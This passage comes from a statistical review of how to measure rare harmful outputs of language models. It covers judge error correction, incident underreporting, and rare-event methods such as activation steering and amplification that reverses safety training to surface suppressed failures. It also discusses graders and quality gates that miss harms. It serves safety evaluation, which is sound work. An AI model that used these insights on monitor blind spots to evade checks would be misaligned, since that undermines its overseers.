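Here t′ is the converted threshold, n is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the labelled set. A system passes if its flag rate is below t′ minus the margin. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the method kept the chance of passing a bad system near the intended 5%.

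Feng and colleagues' main synthetic experiment used a failure threshold of 25%, and the method behaves very differently at 0.1%. With 500 labelled harmless outputs, the last term alone makes the margin about 0.33%, which is more than the converted threshold of 0.28%, so no system could pass, even with unlimited judged outputs. A perfectly harmless system would need about 8,500 labelled harmless outputs for an even chance of passing. If people labelled the test outputs directly instead, 2,995 with no failures would be enough. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures, and suggest exact limits as a future improvement.

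They also derive the condition under which a judge adds anything to the human labels. For a system near the 0.1% threshold and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about 0.05%. The judge in the running example has a rate of 0.2%, about four times that limit.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, using the labelled data to restrict the error rates to plausible ranges. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but they are far too small to replace thousands of missing labels.

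Reusing error rates from an earlier system saves labeling, but the rates may not fit the new system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines comparisons between two models that share one set of estimated error rates. Any mismatch between the shared rates and a model's actual rates biases the comparison, and the bias grows as s − f shrinks. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge had an s − f of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In the case study, a shared correction ranked the better model as worse with high confidence. Reused rates can also cause errors when s − f is large, as in the running example, where it is 0.798. If a new version's writing style raises f from 0.2% to 0.3%, the old correction produces an estimated harm rate of 0.125% for a harmless system.

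### Rechecking every flag

When harms are rare, there are few flags, so people can usually recheck them all. If the recheck is accurate, it removes the false positives, and f no longer affects the confirmed count. The recheck doesn't recover harms the grader missed, so the confirmed count follows a binomial distribution with rate s·p instead of p.

When three of 1,000 tests are flagged, reading the three flagged outputs is more informative than labelling 500 harmless ones. The exceedance probability becomes 0.45 if all three flags are false, 0.81 if one is real, 0.95 if two are real and 0.99 if all three are real.

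When no flag survives the recheck, the 95% upper limit solves (1 − s·p)ⁿ = 0.05, so it is the ordinary limit divided by the sensitivity s. A sensitivity of 0.8 raises the limit from 0.299% to 0.374%. If s could be as low as 0.5, the limit to report is 0.6%.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs four of the paper's six authors. A language-model judge flagged 800 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of them, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed 80 and found three in which the chatbot had offered no crisis resources.

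To measure what the judge missed, clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing its verdicts. Six contained real risk, and the judge had flagged all six, along with five others. Its measured sensitivity was 100%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by each end of that interval and estimate 3 to 5.5 failures in all, or 0.015% to 0.028% of conversations.

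That range is too narrow because it leaves out the chance variation in the count. The one-sided 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.75, and dividing it by 0.54 gives about 14 failures, or 0.07%. The sensitivity is also an average over all risky conversations, while the failures may be concentrated in those where the risk is hard to recognize. One user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colors, and the safety classifier missed it. A judge may well miss the same conversations as the chatbot.

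Screening still helps a great deal if the sensitivity estimate is roughly right. With a limit of 0.1% and a uniform prior, the exceedance probability is 0.55 after no failures in 600 random conversations. It is 0.006 after three confirmed failures in 20,000 screened conversations, even at a sensitivity of 54%.

But dividing by s requires some evidence that s is above zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automated quality gate for an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. No formula can correct a count of zero from such a gate. Developers can check for this fault with little effort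 by feeding known harmful outputs through the whole grading process.

Human reviewers also miss defects. When two annotators independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8. The clinicians who scored responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The s in the formula should therefore be the combined sensitivity of the grader and the reviewer.

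### Incident databases and user reports

In a record of real use, a harm is counted only if somebody notices and reports it. The share of harms that people report plays the same role as s, but it is usually unknown and can be very low.

Suppose a service has handled 10,000 conversations and received either no reports of harm or one confirmed by staff. The table gives the exceedance probability for a threshold of 0.1% under a uniform prior.

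| Share of harms reported | No report in 10,000 uses | One confirmed report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.007 | 0.04 |

If 10% of incidents are reported, the 10,000 uses provide as much information as 1,000 perfectly graded tests. The service can look safe or almost certainly over its limit depending on the reporting share assumed, and that share can't be estimated from the record.

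If an analyst initially considers the three shares equally likely, the probability under the uniform prior is 0.84. The absence of reports is evidence that few people report, so Bayes' rule shifts most of the weight to the 1% share. Simply averaging the first column would give 0.43, which is wrong because it ignores that evidence.

Hospital data give some idea of what share of incidents goes unrecorded or unreported. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals' own systems missed half of the patient harm that US government inspectors identified. Even a legal duty to report may not help much. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals passed on only 5 of 15 recorded events that the rules required them to report.

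*Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 studies, which found that a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported under voluntary reporting. Severe reactions can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, of which 4% were reported to the national monitoring program.

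Nobody appears to have measured the share of AI incidents in general that get reported, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. The best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor, rely heavily on news coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The count also depends on a few volunteers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions that the AI Incident Database had received. Companies know more, but a written record of harm can become evidence against them in court, as McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026).

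California requires companies to report self-driving car collisions, so news-based incident counts can be checked against those reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the reports with 75 incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12. News-based counts are therefore an unreliable measure even of whether harm is rising or falling.

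The number of uses is often unknown too. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) observes that reported harms could double because systems fail more often, because reporting has improved or because use has doubled. Santoro considers self-driving cars the one exception, since their mileage is known. An error in the number of uses has the same effect as an error of the same proportion in the reporting share, because the calculation depends only on their product. If the service above had handled 1,000 conversations instead of 10,000, with a reporting share of 10%, the exceedance probability after no reports would be 0.90.

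A company can estimate the share of harmful conversations that users report by having people review a random sample of conversations and checking which of the harmful ones were reported. If about 0.1% of conversations are harmful, this takes tens of thousands of conversations or a good screening judge. The company also has to count incidents rather than reports, since one widely publicized event can produce a cluster of reports.

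Incident records are much better evidence that a system is over its limit than that it is under it. Unreported incidents can only make the true rate higher than the recorded rate, so 20 separate, confirmed incidents in 10,000 uses give an exceedance probability of at least 0.998, whatever share of incidents is reported.

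## Harm rates too low to measure by direct sampling

For a severe harm, a limit of 1 in 1,000 may be far too loose. Ruling out a harm rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent tests without a single harmful event, so 1,000 such tests provide almost no evidence that the rate is below that limit. Grading adds more work, since a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.2% would raise about 6,000 false alarms in 3 million tests.

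Rates this low still matter for widely used systems. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior could occur thousands of times a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*).

Researchers have therefore tried to learn more from each test than whether the output was harmful. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it could produce next. Anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular output was, even if it never appeared. Methods that use this information can estimate much lower rates than direct sampling can, but their assumptions are harder to check.

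### Forecasting the worst query

A query that has produced only harmless responses can still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

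Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast the worst query that a model will meet in a much larger deployment. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a test set of queries, typically 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. Estimate each query's risk r, the probability that a response to it shows the harmful behavior.
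3. Convert each risk to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r), which rises with the risk.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that about one query in n should exceed, and convert that score back to a risk.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions those values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. Under that assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst risk by the same factor. Suppose that 1 query in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁸ and 1 in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and it shrinks by another quarter at each further step. The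 forecast is therefore 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 0.003%, for 1 query in 10,000 and about 0.04% for 1 in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The forecasts of the worst risk missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that share and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

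To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions rather than the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted every response that contained a key term, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The forecast is a single number without an interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Their published errors can serve as a rough substitute for an interval. If the forecast is a tenth of the limit, the worst query exceeds the limit only if the forecast is more than ten times too low, and at most 28% of the published forecasts were too low by that much. That figure applies only to similar cases. The experiments never went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. The deployment queries also always came from the same source as the test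 queries, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

### Importance sampling

Estimating the risk of every query by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, which draws outputs from an altered model that fails often and then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful output x counts not as one event but as its weight:

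w(x) = (probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the altered model)

The estimated risk is the sum of these weights divided by the number of outputs drawn. Suppose that 1,000 outputs include 100 harmful ones, each 10,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or 10⁻⁵. Such estimates are correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

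Angell and colleagues alter the model by *activation steering*. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, and add the average difference to its activations while it writes. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the method matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples per query. But 10,000 direct samples are too few to check the lowest estimates. For one request to the model Phi-4, the method estimated a risk of 5 × 10⁻¹². A rewording with nearly the same meaning had a risk of 0.15%, so a precise estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict how the model will respond when other users word the request differently.

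To get from single queries to a whole population of them, Angell and colleagues use

P(at least one of n queries has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ. This is an exceedance probability, but it concerns the worst query rather than the harm rate, and the chance in it comes from which queries users happen to send. It also treats F as known. If 1 query in 1,000 has a risk above 1%, then 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including such a query. But if a test set of 1,000 queries contains none, the observed F is 1 and the formula gives zero for any number of new queries.

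The binomial limit now applies to queries, as it did to responses. If a test of 1,000 queries includes no risky ones, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the share of risky queries is 0.3%. At that share, another 1,000 queries would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Estimating the risk of each tested query more accurately doesn't account for queries the test missed. If 1 query in 10,000 has a 10% risk of harm, those queries alone contribute 10⁻⁵ to the harm rate, and a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing them all.

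Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests to predict the worst risk in the rest, and the predictions were accurate. They split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request were in both groups, which made the test easier than forecasting for entirely new requests.

### Amplified failures and missing kinds of failure

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* alters the model in a different way. It compares the model before and after safety training to calculate how the training changed the probability of each token. Reversing that change, and continuing in the same direction past the version without safety training, makes the suppressed failures common again. A scan that needs no labels picks a suitable strength for the reversal. The method then draws and labels 1,024 outputs at that strength, about as many as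 there are tests in the running example.

These outputs yield two estimates. One is ordinary importance sampling. The other extrapolates: the token probabilities of each failed output show how fast it becomes rarer as the amplification weakens, and their average gives the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. For a target that is d steps away,

ln(target rate) ≈ ln(amplified rate) − s·d

In the leading example, the model writes code that compares secret tokens in a way that could leak them. Of 1,024 amplified outputs, 124 (12%) failed, and the safety-trained model was 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.5 per step, the estimated rate would be 0.12 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of about three.

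For 37 of 41 targets, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. The rates went as low as a few in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, completing short pieces of code for fixed prompts.

Importance sampling did much worse on some of the longer pieces of code, because the amplified model seldom made the mistakes that the target model makes. Suppose that the target model's true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, and that 90% of its failures are of type B and 10% of type A. The amplified model produces type A in 10% of its outputs but type B in only 1 in 100,000. A batch of 1,000 outputs then contains about 100 failures of type A and, 99% of the time, none of type B. The estimate is 10⁻⁶, ten times too low, and any interval calculated from those 100 similar failures will be narrow. In the remaining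 1% of batches, one failure of type B has a weight of 0.9 and raises the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, ninety times too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over many batches to the true rate.

The table shows some of the reported results as ratios of the estimate to the direct count, with 95% bootstrap intervals. Coverage is the share of the target model's failures that also occurred among the amplified ones.

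| Coverage | Direct rate | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 (0.75 to 2.31) | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.02) |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 (0.38 to 2.42) | 11 (0.19 to 52) |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 (0.058 to 0.26) | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 (3.22 to 8.20) | 1.32 (0.85 to 2.11) |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 (1.28 to 2.81) | 1.08 (0.58 to 1.91) |

In the first row, importance sampling gives a rate almost 80 times too low, with an interval far from the true rate. The bootstrap can only resample failures in the batch. A tester can't check the interval's coverage either, because calculating it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but in the third row both are far too low and differ only threefold.

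A common check is the effective sample size of the weighted outputs, which falls when a few of them carry most of the weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which alters the model by changing its parameters, calculates the effective sample size both for the whole batch and for the failures alone. This check detects uneven weights, but not failures missing from the sample. In the made-up case, the 100 failures of type A could all have equal weights and would pass the check.

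### Splitting and weighted ensembles

*Splitting* breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If an event has six stages, and one in ten of the samples that reach each stage pass it, the event's probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, 6,000 in all, the standard error is about 23% of the rate. Direct sampling would need more than 18 million samples to be as precise. In practice the error from splitting is larger, because each stage starts from copies of the samples that survived the previous one, and copies are not independent.

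*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) sets its stages during the run, each more severe than the last. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its text. Their estimates therefore depend on how well a fitted curve describes the activations, and some activations the search reaches may not correspond to any real text.

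Liu and colleagues use a relative of splitting, the *weighted ensemble*, which physicists developed to simulate molecules. It works on many unfinished outputs at once:

- Each output starts with the same weight, and the weights add up to 1.
- The original model extends every output by a few tokens.
- The method sorts the outputs into groups according to how likely they seem to end in the harmful event.
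- It copies outputs in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, keeping the total weight of each group the same.
- After several rounds, the estimate is the total weight of the outputs that ended in the event.

For example, 100 outputs might each have a weight of 0.01, with only two in the promising group. The method could replace them with 50 promising outputs of weight 0.0004 each and 50 others of weight 0.0196 each. Half of the computation then goes to the promising group, which still has a total weight of 0.02. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method forms the groups, although poor groups make it less precise.

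In the main experiment, a small story-writing model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. A direct count over about a million samples gave a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the weighted ensemble averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, which is 4% higher. This agreement is weak evidence that the ensemble is accurate, because the direct count rests on 13 events and has a 95% interval from 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

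Estimates from single runs of the weighted ensemble had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the rate itself. The same number of direct samples would have given a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the ensemble was about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples. The method of Angell and colleagues was less precise than direct sampling in this experiment, with a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. To bring the standard error down to a quarter of the rate, the weighted ensemble would still need about 600,000 samples, compared with 1.3 million for direct sampling.

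The gain also depends on the signal used to form the groups. The best version used the model's internal activations early in the story and a toxicity score later. With the toxicity score alone, the method was less efficient than direct sampling, and with random groups it returned zero in 91% of runs.

The versions guided by activations have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for harm, which raised the true rate in one example from 0.004% to 0.029%. Using the old samples, the versions guided by activations estimated the new rate to within about 2%. Two importance-sampling methods gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on outputs that met the old definition.

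### Proven bounds

A *sound* bound, unlike a 95% confidence limit, is never wrong as long as the calculation uses the model's actual token probabilities and the rule for recognizing harm is correct.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* treats all possible responses to a prompt as branches of a tree. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A search follows branches that look likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. Because the model could produce each of these responses, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. A poor search gives a smaller total, but the bound is still valid.

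In one experiment, the prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and direct sampling and a search method could each generate only 1,000 tokens. Direct sampling produced about 70 responses, none of them harmful, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 4.9% for the probability of a harmful response. The search gave a proven lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ on that probability. For Phi-4, with a similar prompt and nearly deterministic output, one lower bound was about 10⁻³⁴. A response counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list, so these bounds apply to the probability that a listed term appears, not the probability that the response is dangerous.

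If a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response is above the threshold, the prompt is over its limit. A lower bound can't prove that a prompt is within its limit, because the true probability could be anywhere above the bound. That proof requires an upper bound, which has to count every unexplored response as harmful.

*BEAVER* (2025) calculates upper and lower bounds. It certifies a prompt as safe or risky when both bounds fall on the same side of the threshold, and otherwise leaves it undecided. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar method on a simplified copy of the model, which keeps some paths at their original probabilities and sends the rest to a separate endpoint. To certify a prompt as safe at a limit of 0.1%, such a method must account for at least 99.9% of the probability, which is difficult for long texts. If the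 search leaves 0.01% of the probability unexplored at each token, about 1% is unexplored after 100 tokens, and the upper bound can't be lower than that.

Each bound also applies to only one prompt. If a developer certified 1,000 randomly chosen prompts as safe, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of all prompts that are unsafe would still be 0.3%.

### Scoring estimates of tiny rates

Researchers who compare these methods need a measure of error that works across many orders of magnitude. Squared error barely registers mistakes about very small rates, and measures that use logarithms become infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, the penalty is

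∫ (x − p)/(x + ε)^α dx, with x running from p to p̂

multiplied by p^(α−2), so that a tenfold error costs about the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. At α = 1.5, tenfold errors in either direction cost about the same. At α = 2, with ε at 1% of the true rate, a tenfold overestimate costs 1.4, a tenfold underestimate 6.0 and an estimate of zero 95. For a single event, the true rate always has the lowest penalty, so an estimator can't gain by shading its answers.

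The choice of α can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu used three small models and estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top prediction for random text, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At α = 1.5, their splitting method outperformed the strongest earlier method on two models and tied with it on the third. At α = 2, the earlier method did better because it tends to overestimate. The α = 2 setting is better for checking a safety limit, since underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

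The score can be computed only where the true rate is known, so it can help in choosing a method but can't show how far off a new estimate is. The rates treated as true in this comparison are also uncertain. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, a reference set of 4.3 billion samples contains about four events, so the estimated rate has a standard error of 48%.

### From an estimate to an exceedance probability

The binomial formulas require a count of events in independent draws from the system itself, and these methods don't produce one. The 124 failures in 1,024 amplified outputs give a valid Clopper–Pearson interval, but only for the amplified model's failure rate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals for direct samples and bootstrap intervals for estimates that combine several altered versions of a model.

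An exceedance probability for a rare-event estimate needs its own error distribution, which can come from repeated runs or from tests on cases with known rates. Repeated runs measure only random error, since they can all miss the same kind of failure. Tests on known cases also reveal systematic error, but the results apply to a new case only if it resembles the known ones.

*ALE* provides such a record for its 12 targets with longer code. The extrapolated estimates averaged 1.21 times the direct rate, and one standard deviation was a factor of 2.36. Importance sampling estimates from the same batches averaged 0.78 times the direct rate, and one standard deviation was a factor of 6.25. Suppose a new estimate is 5 in 100,000 and the limit is 10 in 100,000. If the errors are log-normal and serve as a confidence distribution for the true rate, the exceedance probability is 15% for extrapolation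 and 40% for importance sampling. Mistakenly treating the estimate as 5 events in 100,000 tests would give 7% under the uniform prior. Twelve targets are too few to establish how often very large errors occur, so even the 15% is rough.

The rule of three cannot supply an upper limit when sampling from an altered model or a weighted ensemble gives an estimate of zero. The rule requires independent tests of the original model, but an altered model produces outputs with different probabilities, and outputs in a weighted ensemble often share their opening words. Sound bounds on the harm rate need no error distribution, but they give an exceedance probability only when they establish whether the rate is above the threshold, and for a single prompt that probability is then 0 or 1.

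## Sample sizes, decisions and forecasts of future incidents

### How many tests to plan

A developer who knows the threshold can work out before testing how many clean tests would be enough. Under the uniform prior, the exceedance probability after n clean tests is (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this equal to a target α and solving for n gives

n = ln α / ln(1 − t) − 1, rounded up

For small thresholds this is about 3/t for a target of 5% and 4.6/t for 1%. The Jeffreys prior needs about 1.9/t and 3.3/t.

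| Threshold | Uniform, 5% | Uniform, 1% | Jeffreys, 5% | Jeffreys, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 | 458 | 191 | 330 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 4,602 | 1,920 | 3,316 |
| 0.01% | 29,955 | 46,049 | 19,207 | 33,173 |
| 0.001% | 299,571 | 460,514 | 192,072 | 331,743 |

Lowering the target exceedance probability from 5% to 1% takes only 54% more tests under the uniform prior, while lowering the harm-rate threshold tenfold takes ten times as many. These figures assume independent tests and perfect grading. If the grader catches 80% of harmful outputs, the number of tests needed rises from 2,994 to about 3,740.

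They also assume that no test produces harm, but even a good system may produce some. A system with a harm rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold in the running example, has only a 74% chance of completing 2,994 tests without a harmful event. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) therefore recommends choosing the sample size by its *assurance*, the probability that the planned test will succeed, averaged over the developer's beliefs about the system. The prior used for planning can differ from the one used to judge the result.

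Under the Beta(1, 2499) prior fitted earlier to ten previous versions, the 2,994-test plan has an assurance of only 45%. The assurance rises to 57% with 4,740 tests and one allowed event, and to 63% with 6,300 tests and two allowed events. All three plans are equally strict if the developer picks one in advance.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered what to do when a planned test fails. Their case was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, which was supposed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The utility planned 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,602 in the table. If the software failed, engineers would fix the fault, and one proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and set it the same test again. Littlewood and Wright object that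 this ignores the bad news. They count every failure, even after its repair, and raise the total number of demands accordingly:

| Failures so far | Total demands needed for a 1% exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |
| 9 | 18,778 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software must complete another 5,635 demands without failure, more than the original test required. If it comes on demand 4,602, another 2,033 are enough. The rule does not count the repair as an improvement, but it also does not allow for a repair that introduces a new fault. Because the test grows after each failure, a system exactly at the threshold has about a 2.4% chance of passing, rather than 1%, if the tester allows up to three failures.

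Planning is harder for kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT would have to be for an audit of about 700,000 responses to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, they allowed 0.5% for each. The chance of missing a kind is that low if the sample contains 20 cases of it on average, a rate of about 0.003%. The rule of three would give 0.0004% for the same sample, but it covers a single harm that the tester already knows how to recognize.

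### How much a clean result is worth

*Weight of evidence* measures how far a result should shift someone's opinion, whatever that opinion was beforehand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates it by comparing two possible harm rates, a higher one p₁ and a lower one p₀. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean record is its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

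Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The posterior odds of the higher rate are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. For 1,000 clean tests and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.61, so the clean record favors the lower rate by a factor of 1.65. If one test produces harm, p₁/p₀ replaces one of the n harmless factors in Λ. Λ is then 1.21, which slightly favors the higher rate.

The table applies the formula to other pairs in which the lower rate is half the higher one.

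| Rates compared | No event in 1,000 | One event in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | favors the lower by 154 | favors the lower by 77 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | favors the lower by 1.65 | favors the higher by 1.21 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | favors the lower by 1.05 | favors the higher by 1.90 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | favors the lower by 1.005 | favors the higher by 1.99 |

As harm becomes rarer, a clean record loses almost all its weight, because both rates predict it. One harmful event keeps its weight, since it remains about twice as likely at the higher rate. The two results carry equal weight when the higher rate is about

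ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

where r is the lower rate divided by the higher. For a halved rate this is 0.069% with 1,000 tests and 0.133% with 520, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. Below that rate, one harmful output says more than a clean record.

Above the crossing rate, a clean record is stronger evidence than one harmful output, but both results can favor the same rate. With 520 tests and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the paper finds that a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. Both favor the lower rate, because a system with a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs. The clean record outweighs evidence for the higher rate only between the crossing rate and twice that rate.

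The same paper tabulates what it calls *false certification*, the chance that a system with a given harm rate passes a test without any harmful output. The column for 1,000 tests follows from the same formula, (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True harm rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 1,000 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 36.8% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
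| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A system with a harm rate of 0.1% therefore has a 59% chance of completing 520 tests without causing harm. The share of passing systems that have such a rate is a different quantity, as the earlier example of two laboratories showed.

Showing that a new version is safer than an old one takes even more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 tests of each version, whereas 299 clean tests are enough to bound one version's rate at 1%. Detecting a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% with the same probability takes about 37,000 tests of each.

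### What two rates leave out

A comparison of two rates doesn't require a complete prior, so it is easy to explain and check. But the answer depends on which two rates the analyst picks. Shifting the odds tenfold toward the lower rate takes 4,602 clean tests if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and about 2,560 if they are 0.1% and 0.01%.

The comparison also ignores every other rate. A full posterior averages the likelihood over all rates above the threshold and over all those below it, weighted by the prior. Under the uniform prior, the odds that the system exceeds 0.1% are 999 to 1 before the test and 0.58 to 1 after 1,000 clean tests. The test therefore reduces the odds by a factor of about 1,700, rather than 1.65. Under the Jeffreys prior, the factor is about 260.

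The two large factors are less impressive than they look because most of the shift comes from ruling out harm rates such as 10% or 50%, which few people would have suspected in a carefully built system. The factor of 1.65 better describes what 1,000 tests contribute to a close decision, but judging how probable an unacceptable rate still is requires the posterior.

Better tests can help more than additional ones. Suppose that a team of attackers would succeed 90% of the time against a system with a certain flaw and 10% of the time against one without it. If one complete attempt fails, the odds that the system has the flaw fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 results without harm to reduce the odds of a 0.1% harm rate, relative to a 0.05% rate, by the same factor. If the attackers would also succeed 85% of the time against a system without the flaw,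 one failed attempt lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These success rates are illustrative, and a laboratory would have to measure them on systems known to have the flaw and systems known not to. The test also wouldn't measure how often ordinary use leads to harm.

### When the odds justify deployment

Whether an exceedance probability is low enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let A be the cost of deploying a system that is over its limit, and D the cost of holding back a system that is within it. If P is the exceedance probability, the expected loss is P·A from deploying and (1 − P)·D from holding back. Deployment has the lower expected loss when

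P/(1 − P) < D/A = 1/L

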